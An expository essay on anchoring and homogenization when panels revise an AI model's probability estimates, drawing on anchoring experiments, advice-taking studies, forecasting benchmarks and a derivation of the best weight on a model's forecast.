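# Anchoring and homogenization when people revise AI-supplied probabilities

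## What it means to revise a model's estimate

Forecasters, grant reviewers and medical specialists increasingly work with a probability from an AI model and must decide how far to agree with it. Suppose a health ministry convenes a panel of 25 people to forecast whether a regulator will approve a new vaccine within the year. A model puts the chance at 60%. Each member may revise that number, and the ministry will use the average of their answers as its forecast. One member has heard from an inspector about trouble at the factory. Several have read the same news stories that went into the model's estimate. If most answers fall between 55% and 65%, the ministry cannot tell from the answers alone whether members checked the model's work and agreed, or made little or no change because the number looked reasonable.

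The 60% here is a default, the estimate a model supplies as the starting point for a person's answer. A crowd average is the mean or median of the panel's answers, used as a single forecast.

### When the person sees the number

In a default-first procedure, a panel member sees the 60% before forming an estimate. In an own-first procedure, the member records an estimate before seeing the model's, and may then revise it. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these procedures "AI-first" and "human-first", and *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) calls them one-step and two-step workflows.

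Fogliato and colleagues tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and used a slider from 0% to 100% to give the likelihood that each of 33 possible findings was present. The default-first group saw the model's likelihoods from the start, while the own-first group saw them only after entering provisional answers. The default-first group agreed with the model more, whether or not it was right. But the own-first group rarely changed their provisional answers, even when the model's likelihoods differed from theirs, so own-first is not a neutral way to find out what people think of a model. Someone who has already entered 30% also has a starting number, which they may feel bound to defend.

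The default answer on the screen also matters. In that experiment, the slider started at 0% for everyone, with the model's figure next to it, so a radiologist had to move it to agree that a finding was likely. If a form is instead prefilled with the model's estimate, say 60%, a member who does nothing submits that estimate.

Reading order can matter even when the model supplies prose instead of a probability. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read user reviews and an AI summary and then gave ratings. The summary moved the ratings more when it came before the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

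Free chat with a model is less structured than either procedure. A panel member might ask for the regulator's past approval rates, argue about whether they apply, and only then ask for a probability, or never ask for one. One conversation may include several model estimates, each partly a response to what the member has just typed. Nobody fixes when the member first sees a number, and usually nobody records what the member thought beforehand. Results from default-first and own-first experiments should therefore be applied to chat with some care.

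### Measuring how far people move

In the own-first procedure, each person gives one estimate before seeing the advice and another afterward. Researchers compare these with the advice to calculate the weight on advice, which is how far the person moved toward the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first estimate.

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A person who starts at 30%, sees the model's 60% and settles on 45% has moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the model gives 0 and copying it gives 1. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, trace the formula to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997. Researchers usually use it in "judge-advisor system" experiments, in which a person makes an estimate, receives another from an advisor (human or algorithm) and may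 revise. Across 129 datasets, Bailey and colleagues found an average weight of 0.32 when experimenters' descriptions of the advisor suggested low quality, 0.37 when they were neutral and 0.48 when they suggested high quality.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated a percentage from a tissue image, saw an AI's estimate, and then answered again. In a regression on 560 of these cases, the coefficient was 0.55 on the pathologist's own first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. The two add up to nearly one, so 0.44 can be read as roughly the weight the pathologists gave the AI's estimate.

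The ratio is unreliable when the first estimate and the advice are close together. A member who starts at 58%, sees 60% and drops to 55% has a weight of −1.5, and one who starts at exactly 60% has an undefined weight, because the formula divides by zero. A supplementary analysis in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applies a common fix. It keeps only the rounds with a gap of at least five units, then sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. Both steps are sensible, but the first drops people who already agreed with the advisor, and the second treats people who moved away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

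The same average weight can also result from very different behaviour. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues reanalysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies, separating people who declined the advice, adopted it outright or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. These differences matter for a crowd average. Suppose the panel's first estimates run from 20% to 50%. If everyone moves halfway to the model's 60%, the answers run from 40% to 55%, and the difference between any two members halves. If half the members copy the model and half ignore it, the average weight is again 0.5, but the answers may run from 20% to 60%.

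When people see the default first, they don't record an initial estimate of their own, so nobody can calculate how much weight each person gave the default. The experimenter has to compare people who saw the default with similar people who did not, which only shows how the two groups differ.

Neither order by itself shows bias. Anchoring occurs when a starting number pulls an estimate toward it more than the number's information justifies. A member who moves from 30% to 45% may be using a good model correctly. Calling the movement anchoring requires either some idea of how much weight the model deserved or a starting number that plainly carried no information, as in the classic anchoring experiments.

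### What a panel has to lose

The inspector's story about the factory is private information, meaning relevant information that a person has and the model lacks. Once a decent model is available, such information is the main reason to ask people at all. It is harder to identify than it sounds, because people seldom know what the model's estimate already reflects. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a physician who adjusts an AI's recommendation for key test results without realizing that the recommendation already includes them, and so counts the same evidence twice. On the vaccine panel, the member who adjusts for the inspector's story is adding new evidence, but a member who lowers the 60% because of a hostile newspaper article is double-counting if the model's estimate already reflected the article.

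Now suppose that pooling everything the panel and the model know would give a 40% chance of approval, so the model's 60% is 20 points too high. Suppose too that the members' first estimates scatter evenly around 40%, so their errors cancel and their average is about right. If each member then moves halfway to the model's estimate, each takes on 10 points of its error, and the average rises to about 50%. Those 10 points are shared error, meaning error that all members of a group have in common. Averaging cannot remove it, even if the panel adds many more members who revise toward the same 60%.

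The answers in this example show homogenization, which means that people's estimates differ less because they draw on the same source. Homogenization is not bad in itself. If the model had been right and the members' estimates had been scattered around the wrong number, the same movement would have improved the forecast while making the answers just as alike.

The most common measure in this field of whether a forecast has improved is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The model's 60% estimate scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 if the vaccine is approved and (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36 if it is refused. Somebody who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 every time, which is a useful minimum standard for competence. A single score means little, since the vaccine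 may be refused even if 60% was the best possible estimate, so researchers average over many questions.

### How good the models are now

AI forecasters have recently become about as good as the best human forecasters. They are too good for a panel to ignore, but not so much better than people that the ministry could dismiss the panel.

In the FutureEval tournaments, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters competes against a team of the ten best AI "bots". When a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put the bots 0.26 points per question behind. That is the gap there would be if the professionals gave 60% to something that then happened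 and the bots gave it 59.8%. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large most of the time.

The bot team's score has changed quickly. It was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −8.9 in the fourth, then −17.7 and −20.03 in the first two quarters of 2025. A gap of 20 points is like the difference between forecasts of 49% and 60%. In spring 2026 the score was −1.25. The further change to −0.26 in the summer is too small to distinguish from luck.

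Although the teams tied, Wilson found that four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than a team of the ten best. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, so at least in the spring season the human benchmark was a crowd whose members influenced each other.

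The other main source is ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced it, found that expert forecasters beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, later reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower scores are better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

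The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised the same concern and added that the superforecasters in that exercise had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and update them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It applies less to FutureEval, where the professionals answer new questions each season and can confer, and FutureEval's results are now much the same.

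ForecastBench's market questions bear directly on default-first forecasting because the people answering them were already revising a number that somebody else had supplied. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, pointed out that each question came with a recent market price, which the superforecasters could also see. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged, and found that 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better. The superforecasters and Cassi's system did better. Almost all of those entries are AI systems, so the count doesn't measure human skill at revision, but it does show how easily a forecaster can start from a good number and add nothing to it, or make it worse.

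AI's parity with human forecasters also depends on the type of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judged in November 2026 that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. On conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a market crash, the experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Conditional questions are close to the ones a ministry asks, since it wants to know what will happen if it acts.

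Expense and delay still push organizations towards the model. Alexander estimated that a superforecasting team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimated that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week. The same essay notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. An organizer who asks for an estimate "of your own" may therefore receive one that a model helped shape, and even a carefully designed own-first procedure will not reveal this.

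So a panel member in late 2026 often has good reason to defer to the model and may also know something it lacks. When 25 such people revise the same 60% estimate, three questions are easy to confuse. Do their answers converge on the model's number, and by more than its quality justifies? Do their answers lose what they knew independently, so that the ministry never hears the inspector's story? And is the average of their answers a worse forecast than if they had never seen the model's estimate?

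## The view that a shared starting number biases people and makes them alike

On this view, people stay too close to whatever number they start from, so members of a panel that starts from a model's estimate of 60% take on part of the model's error, use less of what they know, and produce a less accurate average than they would have unaided. The case for this view begins with experiments in which a plainly uninformative starting number still shifted people's estimates.

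### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

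Those medians are group-level answers from similar people to the same question, and they differed by 20 points because the wheel gave each group a different starting number.

People can anchor on a starting number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Their median answers were 2,250 and 512, respectively, and the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that students multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated from the result, but not nearly far enough. If so, a panel member who records 30% in an own-first procedure may have anchored on a rough first thought before seeing the model's estimate.

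*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) introduced a way to compare anchoring across questions. A calibration group first estimated a set of quantities with no anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates then served as the low and high anchors for other groups. The anchoring index measures how far the answers moved relative to the distance between the anchors.

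anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the median answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the length of the Mississippi, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles and the median answers were 300 and 1,500 miles, so the index is (1,500 − 300) / (2,000 − 70), or about 0.62. The calibration group's median answer was 800 miles. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. Across Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, the index ranged from 0 to 0.93.

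The index is much like the weight on advice, but it compares groups, so participants don't have to give a first estimate. Experimenters can therefore use it in default-first procedures, provided they can show different defaults to different people.

### Why people might stay near the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people adjust from the starting number and stop too early. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes the later, more exact version of this idea as a loop. A person checks whether the current number is plausible, moves it a step if it isn't, and repeats this until the number is plausible. Suppose a member of the vaccine panel would find anything from 35% to 50% plausible. Starting from the model's 60%, this member steps down and stops at 50%. If the model's number had been 20%, the same member would have stepped up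 and stopped at 35%.

If people adjust away from an anchor in steps, those in a hurry should take fewer steps and stay closer to it. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time pressure. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing an anchor of half or twice the true length. Estimates averaged about 1,570 km longer with the high anchors than with the low ones, although the rivers were on average equally long. A two-minute limit did not significantly increase anchoring compared with no limit. People with the limit finished in about half the time but didn't report feeling more pressed, so this study is a weaker test of time pressure than it appears. The other three studies limited the time for each question instead and also found no effect.

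A different explanation is selective recall. According to *Hypothesis-Consistent Testing and Semantic Priming in the Anchoring Paradigm* (1999), people asked whether a quantity is above or below an anchor first test whether it could be about equal to the anchor. This brings to mind evidence that fits the anchor, and they then base their own estimate on that evidence. A panel member considering whether 60% is right would think of the regulator's past approvals before the inspector's remark about the factory. This would be the most damaging mechanism for the ministry, because the member might never consider the private information.

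The evidence for the selective accessibility theory has weakened. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using a test that earlier researchers had treated as the key sign of selective recall, and the expected result did not appear. It did not appear in a fifth experiment with a changed method either. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* reports a more direct test, in which people made the comparison with an anchor and then named an example from the category. If the anchor had called up fitting evidence, the examples should have leaned towards the anchor, but they did not.

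Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people interpret the response scale without changing what they believe. After a large number, other numbers look smaller than usual. A member who is moderately doubtful about the vaccine might ordinarily write 40%, but 40% looks like strong doubt next to the model's 60%, so the member writes 48% with no change in belief. A distortion of this kind should disappear once people see another number on the same scale, but *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) found that anchoring persisted. Participants compared each of thirteen objects with its own random anchor, all on one scale, before estimating anything, and each anchor still pulled the estimate of its own object.

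People may also dislike making changes that feel extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports preregistered studies that varied how extreme an adjustment seemed, using the last digit of participants' phone numbers to make the variation obviously random. This seems a natural worry for forms that show a default first, because when the screen shows 60%, a member who wants to answer 20% can see how large the disagreement is, and perhaps the chair can too.

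None of these explanations is generally accepted. Röseler and colleagues regard selective recall as refuted and would discard the current adjustment model too, though they still think some model of adjustment is the most promising option. The effect is better established than any explanation of it, so it is hard to predict from theory when an AI default will strongly influence people's estimates.

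### What replications have kept and weakened

In 2014, a collaboration of psychologists called Many Labs repeated four of the estimation questions with more than 5,000 people. Participants told that Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet guessed 11,800 feet on average, while those told that it is lower than 45,500 feet guessed 34,500. The true height is about 29,000 feet. Anchoring was one of the few effects in the project that were larger, in statistical terms, than in the original work. However, the anchors were true statements about the mountain, so participants could reasonably have taken them as clues to its height.

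The broadest summary is *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes. High and low anchors moved answers apart by about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for psychology, and the effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias. It was smaller or absent in several cases, including when people knew the anchor was random, when it measured something else (such as a weight before a question about distance), and when it just happened to be in view.

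The evidence is weakest for that last kind, known as incidental anchoring. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* concludes against it, and David Shanks and colleagues did too in a separate set of studies in 2020. The evidence on random numbers is mixed. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had business students consider paying a price made from the last two digits of their social security numbers. Students with higher digits then offered more for wine and keyboards. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the manipulation, they found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries, as Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects*. But Bahník's thirteen anchors, which were also random, did produce anchoring.

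The wheel of fortune is the most vivid demonstration that anchoring is irrational, but uninformative anchors like it have turned out to have the least dependable effects. Numbers that might be informative, such as an AI model's estimate, influence people more reliably, but it is harder to show that people are making a mistake when they rely on them.

Motivation and expertise don't seem to make people immune to anchoring. Incentives were associated with smaller effects across the published literature, but an earlier version of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, added a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which incentives made no difference. Knowledge of the subject and deliberate attempts at debiasing did weaken the effect there. But the textbook chapter *Anchoring effect* describes trial judges, with more than 15 years' experience on average, whose sentences still followed the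 demands put to them.

An organizer also cannot pick panel members who resist anchors. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues pooled more than 50,000 anchored estimates and concluded that researchers cannot yet reliably measure one person's susceptibility.

Anchoring may depend more on the answer format than on who is answering. In the time-pressure studies, anchoring was inconsistent or absent when people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number. Forecasting forms often use sliders, so results from typed answers may overstate anchoring on those forms.

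### Anchors and whole distributions

In nearly all this research, participants give a single number. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) studied how an anchor affects the rest of a person's beliefs. They asked 732 Americans about the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in central Rome on one Saturday night in February 2023. Some participants estimated the average price. Others drew a histogram of how they thought prices were spread, by dragging bars for 16 price bands. Before that, participants in the anchored groups said whether the average was above or below one of two anchors, $134 or $546. These were the lowest and highest actual prices, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

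Among people who gave an average, the low-anchor group said $292 and the high-anchor group $481, a gap of $189. Among people who drew histograms, the averages implied by their drawings were $339 and $418, a gap of about $80. The anchoring index was 0.53 for stated averages and 0.16 for histograms. Holm and colleagues had predicted this difference because drawing a histogram takes more effort and because a single number resembles a histogram less than it resembles another single number. Their design doesn't separate those reasons.

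If the finding holds elsewhere, it suggests that asking for a distribution is a simple remedy. This is less useful for the vaccine panel, because approval either happens or it doesn't, so a single probability already gives the whole distribution. The remedy is better suited to questions about quantities, such as how many months the regulator will take.

The anchors also changed the shape of the histograms. Those drawn without an anchor had an average standard deviation of $151, compared with $141 with the low anchor and $134 with the high one, so people who had seen an anchor thought prices varied less. The paper's claim that anchors reduce variance rests on this result. However, Holm and colleagues had preregistered a different measure, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which fell only with the high anchor. With the low anchor, the mean fell along with the standard deviation. The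 high anchor also made the histograms more symmetrical by adding weight at the expensive end.

The histograms describe how much hotel prices vary, not how sure a person is of the average, so the narrower ones don't show overconfidence or that anchors make people alike. A footnote in the paper reports how much people differed from one another. The standard deviation of their implied averages was $99.50 without an anchor, $89.90 with the low anchor and $105.60 with the high one. Both anchors moved people's estimates, but only the low-anchor group became more alike.

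The adjustment model would allow for that. If each person adjusts from the anchor only as far as the near edge of the range they find plausible, everyone's answer shifts in the same direction, but the differences between their ranges remain. Answers bunch together when people move a fixed share of the way to the anchor, as in the halfway example above, or when many of them adopt it. Anchoring is therefore better support for the claim that a shared starting number biases people than for the claim that it makes them alike.

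Another result in Holm and colleagues' data complicates this view. The true average price was $279.50, but people without an anchor put it at $363. Although the low anchor was arbitrary, it improved the histogram group's accuracy by bringing their estimate down to $339, which partly corrected an overestimate that people already shared.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

A default supplies a format as well as a number. For rare events, the format can matter more.

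In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chance of catastrophes, including human extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the design. The full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, also covers a survey of 912 college graduates. Answering in percentages, the graduates gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, compared with 1% from the superforecasters and 6% from the experts. The graduates' median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

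The institute then resurveyed people from the same public sample using a different format. Respondents first saw ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

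A 5% chance is 1 in 20, so the median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. No anchoring experiment with hotel prices or rivers has produced a shift nearly that large. On a percentage scale, people who think something is very unlikely tend to answer with a small whole number, and the smallest one above zero is already 1 in 100.

The change in answers can't be attributed to the new format alone, because the survey introduced the examples at the same time. An answer of 1 in 15 million is just past the example of a newborn becoming president, which suggests that some respondents placed extinction by comparing it with the list. A cleaner test would give the same examples in percentages, or use the "1 in X" form without them. Superforecasters may give steadier answers because they regularly work with small probabilities, but the follow-up surveyed only the public.

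Tversky and Kahneman had found a smaller effect of the same kind in 1974, without any examples. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing, one group named values that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high. A second group saw those values and gave the odds that each was too high. If the question's format made no difference, the second group should have given odds of about 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people asked for a probability start from even odds, or from the value in the question, and don't move far enough away.

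Even an empty percentage box contains anchors, so an organizer who hides the model's estimate has not removed every shared starting point. This hardly matters for probabilities around 60%. For a panel on rare disasters, however, switching from "0.01%" to "1 in 10,000" could conceivably move the answers more than changing the model would.

### From one person to a whole panel

When everyone on a panel consults the same model, anchoring leads them to share the model's error, and adding more people to the panel does not average it away. Testing ten times as many people would have let Tversky and Kahneman measure their two groups' medians, 25% and 45%, more precisely, but there is no reason to expect the medians to have moved closer together.

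This is troubling because each member may be right to lean on the model, even if the panel's average gets worse when they all do. Suppose that members' own estimates are typically 20 points off, with independent errors, and that the model is typically 10 points off. Anyone who copies the model halves their typical error. But the average of 25 independent estimates would typically be only 4 points off, because the error of such an average shrinks with the square root of the group's size. If all 25 members copy the model, their average is typically 10 points off.

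The example depends heavily on the forecasters' errors being independent. People who read the same newspapers share a good deal of error before they see a model's forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for the correlation between human forecasters' errors. At 0.2, the panel's unaided average would be off by almost 10 points, and copying the model would make it no less accurate.

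Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the general worry in 2021 as "algorithmic monoculture". The name comes from farming, where a single crop variety may give the best yield in ordinary years and then fall to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan considered algorithms that classify, such as those that screen job applicants. If every employer uses the same algorithm, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere. Employers deciding separately would make different mistakes, and one of them might offer the job. In Spiro's summary, a shared model makes errors perfectly correlated and so removes the benefit of having many decision-makers.

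Spiro extends the argument to forecasting and says that a monoculture does harm only if three conditions hold. The models must have systematic biases. Those biases must be shared across models, since otherwise people could restore diversity by using different models. People must also absorb the biases.

These conditions suit a whole society of forecasters better than a single panel. When a ministry shows everyone the same 60%, agreement between models is irrelevant because only one model is involved. The model doesn't need a systematic bias either, since a quirk in one question is enough to start all 25 members from the same mistake. Systematic bias matters over many questions because, without it, some of the model's errors would be too high and others too low. They would partly cancel across the ministry's forecasts for the year, though each forecast would still have its own error.

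When members work at home and consult whichever model they like, it matters whether the models make the same errors. Twenty-five people using four models would have about four independent opinions between them if the models' errors were unrelated, or effectively one if the models erred together, plus whatever the people added themselves. Developers train their models on much the same public text, which gives some reason to expect shared errors, and Spiro found strongly correlated errors in three models from the GPT-4o generation.

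The argument for absorption relies mainly on anchoring research, which gives good reason to think that people will take on some of a model's error even when they try to be accurate and know the subject. The research is less informative about how much error they will take on, because its anchors were mostly arbitrary and a model's estimate usually isn't. Spiro looked for absorption in Metaculus community forecasts after ChatGPT's release and did not detect it, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

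## The view that moving towards a good estimate is reasonable

A good model's estimate deserves more attention than the arbitrary starting numbers in most anchoring experiments. If a panel member thinks the vaccine has a 30% chance of approval, and then learns that a forecaster with a better record says 60%, the member has learned something about the vaccine and should raise their estimate. Psychologists who study advice-taking start from this premise, and for nearly thirty years their main complaint has been that people don't revise their estimates enough.

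### The judge-advisor experiment

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical judge-advisor experiment. Thirty students in Israel estimated the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then gave a final answer to each question after seeing their first answer (1905, say) alongside one from "advisor K" (1830). Each final answer that was more accurate than average earned a shekel, so students had a reason to use the advice well.

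The advice came from earlier students and was about as accurate as the participants' own answers. On average, the advice missed the true date by 50 years and the participants' first answers missed it by 56. Equally good sources deserve equal weight, so a weight of about 0.5 on the advice would have been sensible. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight was 0.44. The participants' average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5.

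Other experimenters found similar results. People moved about 20% to 30% of the way to the advice in Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997). Yaniv and Kleinberger found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion, and called this "egocentric discounting". Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the usual average weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3. Bailey and colleagues found somewhat higher weights in their meta-analysis, and detected no effect of participants' age, gender or culture on those weights.

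These averages include many people who didn't compromise. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarizes four experiments that Jack Soll and Richard Larrick published in 2009. In nearly half of the cases, participants either kept their own estimate or adopted the advisor's. They took a simple average in about a fifth, and gave the two estimates unequal weights in the rest.

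Underweighting advice added little error in Yaniv's experiment. Although the students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, their average error fell from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to the weight on every answer would have reduced the error by only another 3% to 6%, too little to distinguish from chance. But the advisors were no better than the students they advised, and underweighting adds much more error when the advisor is better.

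### Why people hold back

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the advisor's. People who can recall more evidence should then give advice less weight, and they did. The half of the students with more accurate first answers gave the advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the other half. In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable students also gave less weight to advice further from their own answer, with the average falling from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. The less knowledgeable students gave advice a weight of roughly 0.5 at any distance.

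If panel members behave like the knowledgeable students, the member who starts at 10% will move a smaller share of the way to the model's 60% than the member who starts at 45%. That would preserve some disagreement on the panel, but it would also keep some members closer to estimates that are wrong.

Yaniv considered two other explanations, that people overrate themselves and that they want to stay consistent with their first answer. Neither seemed necessary, since the students answered in private, earned money for accuracy and didn't have to justify themselves. However, Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining two other people's estimates, even though they received identical feedback about past accuracy in both cases. This fits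 Yaniv's account, because people don't know the reasons behind either of two strangers' estimates, but attachment to one's own estimate would produce the same result.

People may also misjudge what averaging does. In *Intuitions about combining opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) describe "bracketing", which happens when two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so answers of 1905 and 1830 are wrong by 36 and 39 years, but their average is wrong by less than two. When both estimates fall on the same side, the error of their average equals the mean of their errors. People who expect averaging to give only middling accuracy will therefore undervalue it.

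Reputation matters when people consult the same advisor repeatedly. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisors' reputations formed quickly and that a good one was easier to lose than to gain.

People also take advice for reasons other than accuracy. Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced participants took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as sharing responsibility. A panel member might move towards the model's estimate to share responsibility too, since being wrong alone is more embarrassing.

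Some writers defend taking less advice. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but argues that their habits come from a world in which trusting too readily can be very harmful. A commentator on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* makes a similar argument from evolution, noting that other people may want to mislead us. This reasoning justifies caution towards a stranger better than it justifies caution towards a model whose record the panel can inspect.

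Anchoring is another possible explanation. If people underweight advice because they stay near their own first estimate, then showing them the model's number first would make them stay too close to that number and give too little weight to what they know. The judge-advisor studies can't settle this because in nearly all of them people make their own estimate before seeing the advice. A ministry that shows its panel the 60% from the start shouldn't assume that members will underweight it.

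### The best weight for one person

How far should a panel member move? Bednarik and Schultze derive the answer for two people whose errors are independent, and one more term extends it to correlated errors. Let "error" mean the distance between an estimate and the probability that someone would give after pooling everything the panel and the model know. Suppose that neither the member nor the model is too high or too low on average. The member's errors have a standard deviation of σₚ, the model's have a standard deviation of σₘ, and the correlation between them is ρ. If the member gives the model a weight of w, then

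final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × model's estimate

variance of its error = (1 − w)²σₚ² + w²σₘ² + 2w(1 − w)ρσₚσₘ

The best weight makes this variance as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

best w = (σₚ² − ρσₚσₘ) / (σₚ² + σₘ² − 2ρσₚσₘ)

For example, a member's errors might have a standard deviation of 0.20 (20 percentage points) and a model's 0.10. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the best weight on the model is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. The combined error then has a variance of 0.2² × 0.04 + 0.8² × 0.01 = 0.008 and a standard deviation of 0.089, which is a little better than the model alone and far better than the member alone.

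Now suppose that the member and the model rely on many of the same news stories, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight on the model becomes (0.04 − 0.01) / (0.05 − 0.02) = 1, so the member should copy the model, and the combined error is the model's 0.10. The member's estimate still contains some information that the model lacks, but its additional errors cancel the benefit of including it.

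| Weight on the model | Error if independent | Error if correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the model) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 (typical in experiments) | 0.143 | 0.157 |
| 0.5 (simple average) | 0.112 | 0.132 |
| 0.8 | 0.089 | 0.106 |
| 1 (copy the model) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The typical weight of 0.3 is too low here. Even with independent errors, a member has to give the model a weight between 0.6 and 1 to do better than submitting its default unchanged.

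In general, the best weight reaches 1 when the correlation equals the model's standard deviation divided by the member's. At higher correlations the best weight exceeds 1, which means moving past the model's estimate, away from one's own. Hardly anyone would do this, and it would be unwise without a very good estimate of the correlation. If the member and the model are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 whatever the correlation, but the gain shrinks as the correlation rises. The best forecasters are now about as accurate as the best AI systems, so they should move roughly halfway to the model's estimate.

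A third experiment by Yaniv shows that advice helps little when the advisor has no independent information. The computer made up the advice by shifting each student's own answer up or down by a fixed number of years. The students still moved towards this advice, but their average error fell only from 65.6 years to 63.4.

Real panel members know neither the standard deviations nor the correlation. Bednarik and Schultze examined what happens when people misjudge their own accuracy relative to the advisor's. They compare accuracy by variance, so the model in this example is four times as accurate as the member. A member who overrates their own relative accuracy by a factor of three will think the model is only a third more accurate, give it a weight of 0.57, and end up with an error of 0.103, slightly worse than copying the model. Misjudgment does less harm when the two are closer in ability.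 Bednarik and Schultze calculate that if one party's error is 50% larger, weighting by perceived accuracy beats a simple average even when the person misjudges the difference by 50% in either direction.

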